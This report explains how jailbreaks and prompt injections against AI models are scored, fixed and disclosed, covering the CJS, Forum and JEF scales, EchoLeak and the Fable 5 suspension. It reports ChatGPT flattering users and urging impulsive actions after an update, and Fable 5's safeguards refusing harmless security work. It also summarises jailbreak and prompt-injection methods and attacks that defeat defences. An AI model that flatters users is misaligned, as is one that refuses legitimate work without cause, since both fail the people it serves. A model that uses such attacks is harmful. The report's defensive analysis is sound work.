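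With a hosted model, customers who did make this adjustment could do little with the result, because only the developer can change the model. The developer is in effect patching for all its users at once. The number of users is part of the developer's own circumstances, just as the payroll server is part of the company's, so only the developer can usefully make the adjustment that CVSS leaves to customers.

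Version 4 of CVSS, released in 2023, has an optional label called *value density*, which comes closer to describing what an AI agent can reach but does not affect the score. It distinguishes a flaw in one person's email program from a flaw in a central server that holds many people's mail.

### Anthropic's scale for cyber jailbreaks

CVSS is a poor fit for jailbreaks because a jailbroken model usually keeps running and leaks nothing. In July 2026, after a reported jailbreak led to the temporary suspension of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It covers only jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Resilient Cyber lists Amazon, Microsoft and Google among the companies helping to draft it.

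An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. The first is *capability gain*, which is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

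*Breadth* is the number of different targets and tasks the technique works on, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0. *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill meant here is skill with language models, whereas capability gain is about hacking expertise. A jailbreak may therefore greatly help expert hackers but take a very patient prompter to operate. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

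The assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five bands, from CJS-0 (None) to CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each band to be several times more serious than the one below it. But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is.

Without this rule, adding the scores could give a useless jailbreak a fairly high total just because it is easy and well known. Expected harm is a product, so a jailbreak that contributes nothing adds no harm.

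The assessor may raise the final band but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when the model has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as a critical and hard-to-find new vulnerability in widely deployed software. It also suggests raising the band when no fix is likely soon, or when the jailbreak becomes materially worse combined with other unfixed ones.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a logging tool that a vast number of Java programs contained, to show how capability gain changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding it in December 2021, and no other tool or model could have done so, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that got a present-day model to find the same vulnerability would be CJS-0, because every scanner now detects it and the capability gain would be zero.

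Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10. This doesn't conflict with the CJS band, because the CVSS score describes what an attack does to a system that still has the vulnerability, while the CJS band describes what the jailbreak adds to attackers' existing abilities.

Under this approach, a jailbreak can become less severe without anyone fixing it if another company releases a model that gives the same help with fewer safeguards. The Fable 5 jailbreak might well have scored close to zero from the start because, according to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models could reproduce what the jailbreak had unlocked. Anthropic drafted the scale after that dispute, so a low score would not be independent support for its side.

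The baseline creates a harder problem when several models share a weakness. Suppose jailbreaks for five companies' models all unlock the same ability. If the assessor scores each jailbreak by treating the other four jailbroken models as tools attackers already have, all five score zero, even though fixing them all would take the ability away from attackers. Anthropic's draft includes scanners and other publicly deployed tools in the baseline, but leaves open whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts.

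### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. Like Anthropic's scale, it rates cyber jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls the two strikingly similar.

The Forum's framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. *Capability gain* and *capability scope* together measure severity, while *ease of deployment* and *ease of discovery* measure likelihood. The assessor adds the severity and likelihood results to get a rating from low to critical.

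| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools can do | About as capable of cyberattacks as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs constant steering by someone highly skilled | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
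| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, special infrastructure or privileged access | Anyone can look it up |

Tom's Hardware gives the example of a model that helps someone flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Attackers can already buy such attacks on the black market, so the capability gain is normally zero. The gain would be higher if the jailbroken model could mount a better attack than the ones on sale.

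The two industry scales define the top score for capability gain differently. Anthropic reserves it for help that matters to experts. The Forum, according to Tom's Hardware, bases it on how the jailbroken model compares with one that has no safeguards. If a middling model can do something that existing tools cannot, a jailbreak that completely unlocks it might therefore get the top score from the Forum but a lower one from Anthropic.

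Tom's Hardware also reports that capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the other scores. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that a platform's ordinary policies and standard cybersecurity ratings should deal with it. The Forum invited comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### 0DIN's formula

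0DIN, a bug bounty for AI models that Mozilla launched in 2024, publishes a scoring formula that anyone can check by hand. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 10:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models. RT, or retargetability, is the share of forbidden subjects it unlocks, and FD is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its answers average 80 per cent quality. Vendors contribute 1.5 points, models 1.05, subjects 2 and answer quality 2.4, for a total score of 6.95.

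0DIN measures a jailbreak's quality with five standard tests. Four check for accurate technical detail about illegal drugs, a nerve agent or anthrax, and the fifth measures how much of a copyrighted novel the model reproduces word for word. To qualify for a bounty, a jailbreak must score at least 70 per cent on a drug or weapon test, or 80 per cent on the copyright test. It must also work on at least one model outside a group of models from xAI, Mistral and Cohere that 0DIN considers too prone to breaking content policies.

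0DIN calls BV and BM the "blast radius". They measure how widely a jailbreak works across vendors and models, not how many people use them. Suppose testers try a jailbreak on 10 models from 5 vendors, and it works only on the model behind the world's most popular chatbot. If it gets perfect answers on every subject, it scores 6.65. An equally powerful jailbreak that works on one model from each of three small vendors scores 7.95, even if those vendors together have a hundredth of the chatbot's users.

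The score also depends on which models the testers choose. In 0DIN's example, the jailbreak works on 7 of 10 models and scores 6.95. If the testers had tried 31 models, the most 0DIN counts, and the jailbreak had worked only on the same 7, the score would have dropped to 6.24, even though the jailbreak would be no weaker and just as many people could use it.

Counting vendors is still useful for disclosure because it shows how many companies need a warning. The version of SSVC for coordinators such as CERT/CC contains a similar question about whether one supplier or several must fix the flaw.

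JEF has no equivalent of capability gain. A jailbreak that works on every model and every subject, with perfect answers, scores 10 even if the same information is in a public library. Anthropic would rate a cyber jailbreak like that CJS-0. When a jailbreak turns out to affect a rival's model too, its JEF score goes up because another vendor is vulnerable, while its capability gain may go down because attackers have one more place to get the same help.

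Capability gain is the better guide for a developer asking what its own fix would achieve, while vendor counts are better for a coordinator asking how much work it would take to remove the problem from every model. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs only one that works, so a second vulnerable vendor adds little to what they can do. But they keep that ability until every vendor has fixed the flaw.

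### Whether the jailbreak scales need a count of users

Neither Anthropic's four axes nor the Forum's four components include the number of people who use the model. Both scales do account for the number of people exposed indirectly. For example, Anthropic's discretionary increase for a new vulnerability in widely deployed software reflects potential victims, who are the users of the software under attack rather than the users of Claude.

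The scores for ease and discoverability partly reflect how many people could carry out an attack. The Forum's discovery score is low if the attacker needs an unusual level of access, such as the privileged account a developer might give a trusted security researcher. A jailbreak in a model open only to vetted testers would therefore tend to rate lower than the same jailbreak in a public model. For misuse, the number of people who could reach the flaw is more relevant than the number of users.

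Leaving out user numbers is defensible for most of the harm these scales cover, because the victims of misuse are usually people other than the model's users. If a scale added points for popularity, a technique would score higher on a popular model even if the same few criminals used it. Staff at a company with several products might then fix the popular one first and leave the criminals a working alternative.

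The defence is weaker for jailbreaks that a novice can use, because casual misuse grows with the number of users. A high score for ease of deployment means that a novice could use the jailbreak, but it doesn't measure how many novices have access to the product.

Adding a score for users would be easy mathematically. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log (N × p × h) = log N + log p + log h

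If each point on a scale stands for the same multiple of harm, adding points is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. With one point for each factor of ten, a product with 10,000 users would get 4 points for N and a product with a billion users would get 9. That 5-point gap is larger than the range of any component in the Forum's framework. A count of users would therefore outweigh the other scores even where it isn't relevant, but leaving it out when the users are the victims can mean ignoring a 100,000-fold difference in harm.

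### Flaws whose victims are the users

The victims of prompt injection are usually the users, and neither industry scale is designed for such attacks. Some cases enter the CVE catalogue and receive a CVSS score instead. Microsoft gave a score of 9.3 to a 2025 vulnerability in its 365 Copilot assistant that could have let a malicious email leak a user's data. The base score would have been the same if only a thousand people had used Copilot.

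Prompt injection tests usually report a success rate, which also leaves out the number of users. The AI safety startup Gray Swan runs a public tracker of such tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers who had up to 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time.

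Suppose 500 million people used assistants built on the Google model and 5 million used assistants built on the Nvidia model. If attackers made 15 attempts against every user and succeeded at the tested rates, they would compromise about 11.5 million people through the Google model, even though it resists attacks better, and 4.7 million through the Nvidia model. The user numbers are made up, and real attackers would not target everyone. A company choosing a model should look at the success rate, but anyone deciding which flaw threatens more people also needs the number of users.

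Harmful behaviour in ordinary use often gets no severity score. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to people who ask innocent questions, nobody has jailbroken it, so the industry scales don't apply. Nothing has leaked or stopped working, so the flaw is also unlikely to get a CVE number or a CVSS score. Ease of weaponization and discoverability mean little without an attacker. Yet this is the kind of flaw where the number of users most directly affects the harm.

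Microsoft and OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common web security risks, take a wider view of AI flaws. Kumari's *Explained* reports Microsoft's position that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data or automated actions, rather than on the jailbreak technique. Cattell and colleagues described Microsoft's bounty rules for prompt injection, which likewise depended on whether the attack reached another user's privileged information. Such a test distinguishes attacks that harm somebody else from those that affect only the attacker, but it doesn't account for how many people are harmed.

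OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, it covers jailbreaks, data poisoning, model manipulation and misaligned agents, and focuses on agents first. A 2025 draft averaged a flaw's CVSS base score with a score for ten traits of the agent, including how independently it acts and which tools it controls. These traits help indicate what a compromised agent could read, change or spend, which is part of exposure, but the draft did not count the agent's users or the people affected by its work.

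Resilient Cyber wants jailbreak scores to account for deployment too. It argues that the same technique creates categorically different risks in a customer-service chatbot and in a model that can act on its own in a company's production systems. It also doubts the credibility of a scale owned by the developers whose models it grades, and would prefer a body such as OWASP to run it. Moving the scale to OWASP would not by itself supply the missing information, which would still be split between developers and their customers.

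Without waiting for a new scale, triage staff can write an estimate of the number of people affected next to the severity score. They can then use the estimate to rank reports, but only when more users would mean more victims. For a prompt injection in an email assistant, the estimate should include the people who have connected a mailbox and those who write to them. For a jailbreak that helps an expert build malware, staff can leave the number of subscribers out of the ranking.

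## Can a flaw in a widely used model be fixed, and at what cost to its users?

A developer can usually stop a known flaw from doing most of its harm, sometimes within days. Removing the underlying weakness is much harder, and most quick fixes make the model less useful to people who were using it properly. When a model is popular, both the protection and the loss of usefulness affect many people.

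### Remedies, from a filter to a withdrawal

The quickest fixes don't change the model itself. Developers add *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. They can train a classifier on examples of a new attack without retraining the main model. They can also edit the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. An edit takes minutes, but the model may not follow the new instructions reliably.

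A second option is to change the product or its permissions. If hidden instructions can make an email assistant send private data to a stranger, the developer can require the assistant to ask its user before it sends anything. The model may still follow the instructions, but it can't send the data without the user's approval. Users lose some of the convenience that made them want an assistant.

A developer can restrict risky abilities to people it has vetted. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from helping with penetration testing, the authorised hacking that companies use to check their own defences. It expects to continue until it has better ways to limit access to known good actors. A developer that has no way to tell its users apart can't build one quickly.

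Rolling back to an older version takes hours or days, and it works only if that version lacks the flaw. Users lose whatever the newer version did better.

Retraining changes how the model behaves, so it can address the cause of a flaw that a filter would only hide. Retraining and testing take weeks or months, and the new training may also change behaviour unrelated to the flaw.

Withdrawing the model can be as fast as changing a filter, but it disrupts users the most. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, and so many people objected that it restored the older model for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. If ChatGPT had 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people.

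### Hosted models, pinned versions and downloaded copies

Unlike a software patch, which customers must install, a fix to a hosted model usually protects every user from their next request. But companies that build products on a hosted model often *pin* them to a dated version so that updates don't change how the products behave. If the developer fixes a flaw by retraining, the fix goes into a new version, and pinned products keep the flaw until their owners switch. The developer can protect those products by placing a filter in front of every version, or by retiring the old version, though each customer must then test its product again. A fix may also arrive later on cloud platforms that sell the model on the developer's behalf.

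An open-weight model is closer to ordinary software, because the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone download it. An added difficulty is that whoever runs the model can remove its filters. How much this matters depends on who the victims are. Suppose 80 per cent of the people running a model switch to a corrected version. If the flaw made the model vulnerable to prompt injection, roughly 80 per cent of the potential victims are now safer. If the flaw was a jailbreak, the correction may achieve almost nothing, because people who want help that the corrected version would refuse will keep the old one.

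One advantage for users of downloaded copies is that nobody else can switch them off. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep using it whatever happens to the developer.

### The price of a wrong refusal

Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, and a new filter wrongly blocks a further 0.1 per cent of them. The filter would turn away 100,000 legitimate requests a day, compared with 1,000 on a model that receives 1 million.

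If each wrong refusal costs the user 50 cents' worth of time, the filter costs users of the popular model about $18 million a year and users of the smaller one about $180,000. If the people harmed without the filter are the users themselves, the harm it prevents grows at least as fast as its cost, so the filter is at least as worthwhile on the popular model as on the smaller one. If the danger comes from a handful of people who could use either model, the filter stops the same handful on both but costs a hundred times more on the popular one.

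Preventing a catastrophe may still be worth $18 million a year. But for this kind of misuse, having many users is a reason to look for a more precise filter and does little to justify a blunt one.

The average rate of wrong refusals also doesn't show which users they affect. If 1 per cent of the requests concern computer security and all the wrong refusals fall there, the filter wrongly blocks 100,000 of those 1 million requests, or one in ten. Most users would notice nothing, while a security engineer might find the model almost unusable.

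Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that filtering with classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of artificial jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in their sample. A version that Anthropic described in January 2026 needed far less computing and refused only 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, though at 100 million requests a day that would still be 50,000 refusals. These are Anthropic's own measurements, but they suggest that engineers who have time to refine a filter can considerably reduce both the ordinary requests it refuses and the computing it needs.

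Addressing a flaw can reduce users' privacy as well as lead to refusals. Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks of Fable 5, a change it says "carries real costs for us with customers". Everyone who uses the model loses some privacy so that the company can catch the few who jailbreak it.

### EchoLeak: a fix that no customer had to install

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about the prompt injection vulnerability in 365 Copilot that Microsoft later scored at 9.3. They called it EchoLeak, and its number in the CVE catalogue is CVE-2025-32711. The attack didn't need the victim to click on anything.

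Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems around the same vulnerability, and finished the work in May. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw publicly in June. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, told customers they didn't need to do anything, and said it knew of no customers harmed by the flaw.

Installation therefore took no time, but the repair took about four months, longer than the 90 days that many researchers allow before they publish. Aim's technology chief told Fortune that this was very slow, and that Microsoft had needed time to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. A company that can change a product for everyone at once still has to work out what to change. Until May, every affected customer depended on Microsoft to fix a problem that most of them had never heard of.

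### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI introduced a flaw into GPT-4o, with no attacker involved, through an update it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that ChatGPT flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week that spring, many of them for personal advice.

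OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward answers that agree with them. The usual pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well. A few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

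The company started with the faster fix, editing the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced the worst of the behaviour. On Monday 28 April it began returning all users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI rolled back the new version four days after releasing it, while the fix for EchoLeak took about four months. OpenAI could act quickly because it had a good version to return to and hardly anyone had come to depend on the new one. Users also helped by reporting much of the problem themselves. If the model had had a thousandth as many users, it might have gone on flattering them for weeks before there were enough complaints to show a pattern.

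A rollback removes only what the latest update added. It could not have fixed EchoLeak, and it would not stop a jailbreak that works on every version. The older GPT-4o flattered users less than its replacement did, but it still flattered them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The main difference is that Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards.

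Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reported a way past those safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, and he did so that day. He added that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

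Officials phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, forbidding it to let any foreign national use either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

The order restricted access for only some users, but Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not check its users' nationality. The programmer Simon Willison had set a script to query Fable 5 about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026). The error message directed him to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order didn't cover.

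#### The government's reasons

Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, wrote that it had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that it had acted reluctantly after he refused, Fortune (2026) reported. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told the outlet that officials had given no details in their first call and that the company had never refused to fix anything.

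The two sides' accounts of those calls can't both be right, and outsiders have no good way to choose between them. The technical worry is easier to assess. Only safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Even if the first people to bypass them found something trivial, officials could reasonably ask what the next ones would find, and they had only hours to judge. One official told Axios that other companies' models didn't raise the same concern because they were less capable than Mythos.

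#### The technical dispute

Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the Amazon researchers had unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a much milder account. Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, had written code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration.

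Anthropic said Fable 5 had blocked such ordinary work because of a *safety margin*. It sets its classifiers to refuse many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very different from its usual form to get through. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer some of these probably harmless requests, but not the dangerous ones. Anthropic classified the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak.

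A wide safety margin, where a model refuses some harmless requests to avoid answering dangerous ones, makes the model safer. But it also creates many more ways to bypass the safeguards and get only harmless output. Someone therefore has to read what a jailbreak produced, because a count of successful bypasses doesn't show whether any of the output was dangerous.

Several security experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who read the Amazon report after Anthropic gave it to her, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. On her company's website, she argued that the ban was weakening defenders, who need to find bugs before attackers do. More than 100 security leaders signed an open letter against the ban, and SC Media quotes their view that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.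 Many signatories use these models in their work, so they had their own reasons to want them back, but they also knew what the models could do.

Much of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic or from someone Anthropic showed the report to. Still, Anthropic's claim about the other models is specific, and any rival with the report could check it. Anthropic also says that testers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's specialists did not consider the original safeguards weak.

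#### Whether the order was the right tool

Lawyers questioned the order on other grounds. Export rules cover goods, software and technical information that cross a border, but a hosted model stays on its servers while people abroad send it questions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) called export controls a blunt tool for this reason. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

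Anthropic objected when a narrow jailbreak led to the recall of Fable 5, a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people." That number is a better measure of the disruption from the recall than of the danger from the jailbreak, since anyone able to misuse the model for a serious attack could have signed up even if it had only had 10,000 users.

Losing access to Fable 5 probably disrupted users less than Anthropic's number suggests. The model had been public for less than four days, which left little time to build anything that relied on it, and users could fall back on Opus 4.8. Cutting off a model after a year of use would disrupt many more businesses.

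#### The return

Talks lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls. Fable 5 came back on 1 July. According to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant jailbreaks. It also began working with other companies on the severity scale for jailbreaks.

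As a technical remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes the blocked request to Opus 4.8. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of getting through, someone who made 100 tries would succeed at least once about 63 per cent of the time. Real tries are unlikely to be independent, and a hundred in a row might well attract attention. Anthropic adds that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

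Anthropic acknowledges in the same post that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no rate. By Anthropic's account, its customers got a model that refuses more of their legitimate work to protect against a technique that had unlocked nothing dangerous. If the government was right about the technique, that protection was worth much more.

### Can developers fix jailbreaks quickly?

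Google doesn't think disclosure programmes suit jailbreaks, and relies instead on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote its explanation that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". This reasoning is sensible, because a bug bounty works well when each report describes a separate fault that an engineer can fix, whereas a jailbreak may be one of thousands of ways to exploit a weakness that comes from how the model learned.

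Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that defenders can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The best evidence is *Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng, Michael and colleagues. They took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies, had a language model write many variations on each example, and trained a filter on the results. The filter cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240, and of attacks that differed from the examples by a factor of more than 15.

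The attackers in that experiment didn't adapt their methods to the filter, but real attackers do. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks designed for each defence. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time.

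Results on commercial models are less bleak because safeguards are getting harder to break, although people who put in the effort still break them. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and more than seven hours in another released six months later. It had also found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The cheap automated search that FAR.AI announced in 2026 found none in GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that someone has since demonstrated one that gets the model to help with cyberattacks, or at least that one exists.

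Google seems justified in doubting that anyone can repair the underlying weakness soon, but that is a poor reason to turn away reports, because even a temporary fix can be worth making.

Suppose attackers find a new jailbreak 30 days after each fix, and the developer learns of it immediately. If the developer takes R days to fix it, attackers have a working jailbreak for R ÷ (R + 30) of the time. That is about 3 per cent of the time if the fix takes one day, and 75 per cent if it takes 90 days. In practice, the developer often learns of a jailbreak late or never, which adds to R. A reporting channel is one of the few ways to shorten that delay.

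Outsiders can rarely fill in these numbers for a real model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak, which would supply R. To learn how long the fixes last, someone would have to keep attacking the repaired model. Rerunning the old attack after each update, as Cattell and colleagues propose, would show whether a fix had stopped working, but it wouldn't detect a new attack that gets around the fix.

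## How long should a finding stay private, and how much should be published?

How long a finder should wait before publishing a flaw depends mainly on how likely others are to find it and how much a deadline speeds up the developer's fix. A deadline does harm if the developer misses it by much, because the flaw is then public before there is a fix.

### Choosing a deadline

Suppose that for every million users, a flaw does 1 unit of harm a day while it is secret and 20 a day once it is public but unfixed. The developer fixes it on day 90 if the deadline is 120 days, on day 45 if it is 45 days, and on day 35, five days late, if it is 30 days. If the finder publishes immediately, the developer drops all other work and fixes it on day 25.

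The table shows the total harm per million users for this flaw and for one that more people rediscover, which does 10 units of harm a day while it stays secret. All the numbers are invented.

| Deadline | Day of fix | Days secret and unfixed | Days public and unfixed | Total at 1 a day while secret | Total at 10 a day while secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 900 |
| 45 days | 45 | 45 | 0 | 45 | 450 |
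| 30 days | 35 | 30 | 5 | 130 | 400 |
| None (published at once) | 25 | 0 | 25 | 500 | 500 |

A 45-day disclosure deadline is best if few people rediscover the flaw. If many do, 30 days is best, even though the developer misses that deadline and attackers have five days to use the public flaw before the developer fixes it.

Cutting the deadline from 45 days to 30 removes 15 days of harm while the finding is private and adds 5 days of harm after it is published. The shorter deadline is therefore better only if publication multiplies the daily harm by less than three. Here publication multiplies it by 20 when rediscovery is rare and by 2 when it is common, so the shorter deadline is better only when rediscovery is common.

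For a product with 200 million users, every total is 200 times larger. With little rediscovery, the 45-day deadline leads to 9,000 units of harm and the 30-day deadline to 26,000, so 45 days is still better. Greater damage per victim also raises every total by the same factor. The number of users therefore matters much more for deciding which flaw to fix first than for setting its deadline.

Economists have modelled the same choice. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu have a public body set the deadline while a vendor decides when to release its patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which adapts this kind of model to the release of AI systems, describes the best policy as a deadline between instant disclosure and secrecy, with three conditions: attackers must not already know the flaw, the vendor must patch it before someone else finds it, and working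 out an attack from the patch must take longer than installing the patch.

The number of users can still affect the best deadline indirectly. More people look for flaws in a popular product, so someone else is more likely to find the same flaw, and keeping it secret does less good. But publishing the flaw may also do more damage, because criminals can profit from a flaw in a popular product that they would ignore in an obscure one.

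Repairs may also take longer when a product has many users. Google (2010) wrote that fixing, testing and releasing a product quickly is especially painful for complicated, widely installed software, and it wanted deadlines to match the complexity of the fix. But a large user base doesn't have to slow repairs. Google (2015) reported that Adobe had fixed, within 90 days, all 37 flaws Project Zero found in Flash, although Flash probably had more installed copies than any other product the team had studied. Some of these effects favor a longer deadline and others a shorter one, so a finder can't choose between 30 and 90 days just by knowing that a product has many users.

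### Do deadlines hurry developers?

The example assumes that developers work faster when publication is near. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 per cent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and responded more slowly to reports that CERT/CC had not handled.

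This is good evidence that publicity speeds up repairs, although finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish at once, and the data come from a time when software companies had much less practice at patching. It doesn't show that instant disclosure reduces harm. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) cites earlier research finding that both disclosure and the release of a patch raise the number of attacks in the short run. Publishing a flaw at once may therefore cause more harm than getting the patch 29 days sooner prevents.

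Project Zero's experience is more relevant to deadlines. For over a decade before the team existed, Google's researchers let vendors set the timetable. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 per cent of 2,131 vulnerabilities before the deadline, according to the team's FAQ, which it keeps up to date (Google Project Zero, 2019). One vendor responded 40 per cent faster than before, and another released security updates twice as often.

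There was no comparison group, and vendors were improving for other reasons. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors prioritized the flaws it reported over those reported without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others found.

Google extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed private for 216 days. These flaws in processor design were present in most of the world's computers and exposed an enormous number of people, but the case for more time came from the unusual difficulty of the repair, which chip makers and operating system developers had to work on together.

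### How often do others find the same flaw?

The best deadline depends heavily on how likely others are to find the same flaw, and the two best-known estimates of this are far apart. One, from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, RAND, 2017), is based on about 200 working attacks that a private group had kept secret. It estimates that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the underlying flaws each year. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI can do in vulnerability research, gives the same figure when explaining why coordinated disclosure treats rediscovery as unlikely.

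*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mostly in web browsers and Google's Android phone software. It estimated that 15 to 20 per cent were found again by someone else within a year. For Android, the share was about 20 per cent within 90 days. If rediscovery happens at a steady rate, RAND's figure implies a chance of only about 1.4 per cent over 90 days.

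Much of the gap comes from the data each team had. RAND's researchers could count only public rediscoveries, so they missed any attackers who found the same flaw and kept it to themselves. Herr and his co-authors counted reports to vendors, many from people seeking rewards for finding flaws in very popular products, and a duplicate report from one of those people does no harm. Neither figure measures the chance that someone malicious finds the flaw. For a leading chatbot, which many people also test, the Android figure is probably the better guide.

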